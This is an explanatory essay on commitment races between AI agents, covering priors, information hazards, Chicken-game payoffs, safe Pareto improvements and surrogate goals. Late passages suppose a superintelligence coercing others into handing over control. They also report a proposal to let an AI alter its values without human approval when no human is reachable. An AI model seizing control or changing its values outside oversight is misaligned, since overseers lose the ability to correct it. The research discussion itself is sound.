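StrivingForLegibility asked whether an agent would end up behaving well from any prior if it could go on observing forever. Yudkowsky had already described priors that make this impossible. An ordinary learner who has watched n drivers, s of whom swerved, might use a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace. An "anti-Laplacian" learner reverses it and expects whatever has happened least often:

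Laplacian: P(next driver swerves) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)
Anti-Laplacian: P(next driver swerves) = (n − s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose every driver goes straight. After watching nine of them, the ordinary learner gives the next driver a 1 in 11 chance of swerving, and the anti-Laplacian gives a 10 in 11 chance. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for winning, −1 for giving way, −10 for a crash), committing to going straight looks better once that chance is above 90 percent. So after the ninth driver, the anti-Laplacian goes straight too. It crashes, becomes even surer that the next driver will swerve, and goes straight again. It is updating correctly from its prior, which implies that a long run is about to end.

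An ignore flag can't help this agent, since the agent would set the flag from the same prior. More thinking doesn't help either, because the agent also scores policies by its prior, and a longer search only finds policies that the prior rates more highly. This undercuts StrivingForLegibility's argument that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updateful one because it can keep searching for better policies and adopt an updateful one whenever that scores higher. The anti-Laplacian agent would do just as badly betting on horses, where nobody is trying to predict it. A design that fails for this prior therefore has no special weakness against harmful facts, and it is too much to ask that a design work for every prior. Soto said he was concerned only with priors that AIs built in the real world might have.

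*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) makes a similar point about possible worlds. It considers an agent that makes an observation at each step and then acts. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, the agent might have to act in 1,023 different situations, which allows 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. For each policy, one can imagine a world that rewards it and punishes all the others, so no policy does well in every world.

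Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from data, deals with this by considering fewer worlds. Suppose someone wants to learn which of the about one million 20-bit strings have a certain property. If any pattern is possible, knowing the answer for all but one string reveals nothing about the last. But if the property depends on just one bit, a dozen random examples will almost always show which. According to *UDT1.01*, an agent whose prior lets it learn quickly is implicitly betting that it lives in a learnable world. A design that works for our prior would rest on a similar bet.

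### How rare harmful facts would have to be

In February 2024 Soto reported that Diffractor had promising unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run, as long as not too much information is counterproductive to learn. Soto compared this condition to assumptions about traps in learning theory. A robot can find its way out of a building by trying every door, unless one opens onto an empty lift shaft. Proofs that a learner will eventually do well often assume there are no such doors, because the robot can't recover from the fall. Harmful information is a similar trap for an updateful agent, which can't undo learning it.

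Good long-run results also require that no single hazard does too much damage. In the earlier example, an agent that calculates digits of pi and always acts on them earns $100 more in each quiz than it would by guessing, and loses $450 in each mugging. Over 1,000 quizzes and 10 muggings, it comes out $95,500 ahead. But if one of those ten hazards had led to a war, no number of quizzes would have made up for it.

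Diffractor began to publish the work on 31 March 2024, as a planned series of ten posts with the algorithm in the eighth. In December 2025 Diffractor's index still listed only the first five, so readers could not yet check the algorithm. The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, does explain when an agent should think for longer before it acts. By the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, waiting is better, provided that for every action A

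value of choosing A now ≤ the value it expects its later self to give A

The condition can fail in Chicken if the other driver can see her commit but can't predict what she would conclude after thinking longer. If she commits now, he swerves, and going straight is worth 1. If she stops to think, he commits first, and her later self will value going straight at −10. The condition also fails if she expects her later estimates to be predictably wrong.

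Diffractor's agent corrects for cases like these. It also has a limited budget for actions it can justify only by their effect on predictors, such as paying the mugger. If such cases are rare, it will probably make most of its decisions based on ordinary consequences. Its promises aren't absolute, so it may break a promise when the whole world is at stake that it would keep when a single life is. Diffractor was still unsure how to decide in general which choices an agent should leave to its earlier self.

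### Recognising harmful facts in advance

Harmful facts could be fairly common and still do little damage if they cluster in subjects that an agent can recognise without studying them. Soto thought agents might notice that discoveries in some areas are usually safe, and that rough rules of this kind could work very well.

Suppose an agent could learn a million facts, of which 1,000 are hazardous. Suppose also that 900 of the hazardous facts belong to subjects that make up just 1 percent of all the facts. If the agent avoids those subjects, it gives up 9,100 harmless facts, and only one in 9,900 of the remaining facts is hazardous. If the hazardous facts were spread evenly across subjects, avoiding the same subjects would exclude only ten of them.

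Some evidence suggests that hazards do cluster. Soto acknowledged that people have learned a great deal of mathematics and science without any obvious loss of bargaining power. Kokotajlo thinks agents can also learn about bargaining itself from history. In some cultures people could bind themselves by oath and lost status if they broke it, and the historical record shows how well different ideas of fairness have worked, even between cultures that didn't share them. But all this evidence comes from dealings between humans. Soto warned that our current knowledge may be almost nothing compared with the complexities of bargaining between superintelligences, and he didn't expect to find a simple boundary around the safe subjects.

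An agent that foresees a particular hazard doesn't need a rough rule, because it can set an ignore flag beforehand, but it can't foresee every hazard. To choose between policies, it has to work out how its actions affect other people, and *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* points out that the resulting beliefs are themselves observations that it had no plan for. It can't leave the response to its starting self, because that self had not yet done the thinking. If it tries to plan for these observations too, the planning will produce more of them.

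### How well agents' priors fit together

Soto's doubts about coordination are largely about agents whose different priors may lead them to make incompatible commitments. But sharing a prior doesn't guarantee coordination, since two drivers who each think the other is 95 percent likely to be flexible (willing to swerve) will crash. The table compares this pair with pairs that include a more cautious driver.

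| First driver's belief | Second driver's belief | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Both commit and crash | −10, −10 |
| 95% | 80% | The first commits and the second swerves | 1, −1 |
| 80% | 80% | Both wait and swerve | 0, 0 |

A confident driver and a cautious one can avoid a crash even though their priors differ, but the cautious one does worse. Agents' priors therefore don't have to match, as long as they lead to compatible actions. Priors that lead agents to make modest demands are compatible with the widest range of other priors, which also makes those agents easier for aggressive ones to exploit.

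StrivingForLegibility suggested that agents could judge joint plans by a shared rule for weighing everyone's interests, so they would need to agree only on how to settle conflicts. But Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over that question because each had its own standard definition of a fair bargain.

### Whether the agent goes on thinking

Even if two agents would both accept the same plan, each has to think about the other to find this out. In what StrivingForLegibility called a logical handshake, each agent carries out its part of a joint plan once it is confident enough that the others will carry out theirs. Soto replied that a commitment race can block this kind of procedure, because an agent may expect to lose by thinking about the others. The handshake works if every agent initially believes that such thinking is safe enough, or that the plan is valuable enough to justify the risk.

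The Chicken payoffs show how much this belief matters. Suppose that if a driver's thinking goes well, she and her opponent agree on a fair plan worth 0 to her, and that if it goes badly, she gives way and gets −1. If p is the chance that her opponent is flexible, committing at once is worth 11p − 10. If she is sure that thinking is safe, she will still commit when p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If she is sure that thinking will go badly, she will commit when p is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. Her fear of thinking therefore changes her choice only when p is between those two figures. Above 91 percent, she commits whatever she believes about thinking, because she expects too much from bullying.

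Soto thought that almost all deliberation is probably safe in practice. He worried that an agent might notice early that it could be in a commitment race, while its prior still contained wild beliefs about important matters.

### What a wrong prior costs

If a driver believes that 95 percent of other drivers are flexible, she commits. How well she does depends on the true figure.

| True share of flexible drivers | Average from committing | Average from waiting |
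|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 90% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 80% | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.5 |

If the true figure is 80 percent, she gets −1.2 at each meeting when waiting would have given her −0.2, so she loses 1 each time by her mistake. If she makes the opposite mistake, believing 80 percent when the truth is 95, she loses only half as much. At the extremes, she can lose 9 by committing wrongly but never more than 1 by waiting wrongly.

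Some doubt can prevent the worse mistake. If she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the true figure is 80 percent instead of 95, her average falls below 90 percent and she waits.

She could also find out more before deciding. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that every driver in town is flexible and a 25 percent chance that only 80 percent are, which averages to 95 percent. If she commits without checking, she expects 0.45. If she checks first, she commits if every driver is flexible, waits otherwise, and expects 0.70. But suppose other drivers know that she checks, and more of them commit because she will then give way. If this made every town the 80 percent kind, she would average −0.2. So she can safely use figures about drivers in general only if drivers don't adjust their behaviour to people who use those figures.

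Soto suggested that competition might eliminate agents that stake too much on their priors. He compared them to gamblers who bet to maximise their expected wealth. Such a gambler stakes everything on each favourable bet, which gives the highest average winnings, but the first loss ruins them. Similarly, even if the 95 percent estimate is correct, a driver who always commits has only a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 meetings without a crash. An updateful driver never crashes but may gradually lose everything to bullies. Soto left open which kind would last longer.

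### Whether capable agents would meet the conditions

Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to have priors that let them coordinate. Soto disagrees, and thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily avoid commitment races from the start.

Kokotajlo is more hopeful, though he still counts commitment races among his top priorities. He suspects that none of the simple rules decision theorists study would do well among many different agents that learn about one another and modify themselves, and that most humans might do better. But an agent could instead maximise its expected payoff while refusing any action that a built-in classifier recognises as letting someone exploit it. Kokotajlo also expects few agents to start out as pure consequentialists, since evolution or training will have given most of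 them some defences against exploitation. Among such agents, a bully gets into a lot of fights, and the others may even gang up on it. If he is right, the share of drivers who give way will often be below 90 percent, too low to make bullying worthwhile.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies bargaining between AIs, replied that a bully can use the same reasoning as its victims. It may think it will lose bargaining power if it compromises whenever others stand firm, and so commit to never accepting a fair deal. It may then refuse to revise its beliefs about the others, for the same reason. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that never gives in may still be badly hurt by opponents who gain nothing by hurting it. DiGiovanni accepted that such stubborn commitments are probably rare.

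Another commenter thought that AIs that learn from humans, or defer to them, would be no better at resisting threats than humans, who often give in. Kokotajlo answered that human societies mostly function anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem, because governments suppress it. The commenter replied that today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and then hand over control.

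DiGiovanni would mostly leave the choice of a bargaining strategy to more capable AIs, and Kokotajlo agreed that designers can do this to some extent. DiGiovanni thinks people should meanwhile add safeguards to limit the damage if bargaining fails.

### Making conflict cheaper

The safeguard DiGiovanni has in mind is a safe Pareto improvement, an agreed change to how a conflict plays out that leaves no party worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Soto gave it as an example of something people could teach a young AI if they saw it about to make a naive commitment, because they are already fairly sure it is safe to know.

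In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament appoints an expert to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Raising an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both experts will raise one. If both demand the desert, there is a war.

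The parliaments can instead agree on new instructions. Neither expert may raise an army, and each must treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The experts then face the same choice as before, with the same rewards and penalties, so they should choose in the same way. But if both make demands, there is no war. With payoffs borrowed from Chicken, the results are:

| What the experts choose | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
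|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Both demand | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

No country does worse in any row, so the parliaments don't have to estimate how likely each row is. In symbols, let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game under the new instructions, Π the outcome that the experts reach, and u the real payoffs. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every player,

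u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

The proof assumes that the experts never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other adopting them, or one could raise an army and take the desert. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses which game other people will play.

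This makes the method unusually useful to agents with different priors. Two drivers who are both 95 percent sure that the other will yield could agree to simulate any crash and accept the simulated result instead of damaging their cars. They would gain however wrong they were about each other. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes simulated wars between AIs for the same reason, and points out that the AIs don't have to agree on what is fair.

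The agenda also describes surrogate goals. An agent could build a successor that cares slightly more about a new goal, such as preserving a pile of worthless marbles, than about what the original agent values. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the marbles, and if they carry out the threat, the original agent loses nothing it cares about.

### Knowing about the safeguard

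An agent that knows conflict will do little harm may demand more. If a crash does the drivers no harm, committing is worth p and waiting is worth −(1 − p), so every driver does better by committing. Suppose a driver believes 80 percent of others are flexible, and commits because she expects any crash to be simulated. Learning about this safeguard is an information hazard for her if the others haven't agreed to it, because the crashes will then be real and she will average −1.2 instead of the −0.2 she would have got by waiting.

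Other agents may also refuse to take part if they expect this to happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions they might impose. The first is that an agent demand the same whether or not its opponent takes part. The second is that it demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't take part. An agent that asks for 60 percent of a pie in either case meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50 percent had it known there would be no safeguard. To meet the second, it must keep its knowledge of the safeguard from affecting its demands, so it needs an ignore flag. The Center isn't yet sure the second condition is necessary.

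The agenda cites a 2024 proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, each agent will prefer to take part, and none will end up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. The proof assumes that agents commit independently of one another, that they don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join, and that they can verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances. The Center wants to test or relax all three assumptions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that are easier to check. For example, anyone who watches the game can see whether a player has broken a promise not to use certain actions.

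Agents might also insist on different safeguards, which would bring back the problem the safeguards were meant to solve. An early decision could also rule safeguards out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human.

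Leaving this work to later AIs also has risks. The Center has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with ample background material, though it expects them to improve. Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI whose prior leads it to commit before it has thought about bargaining won't discover surrogate goals in time, so people would have to teach it about them first.
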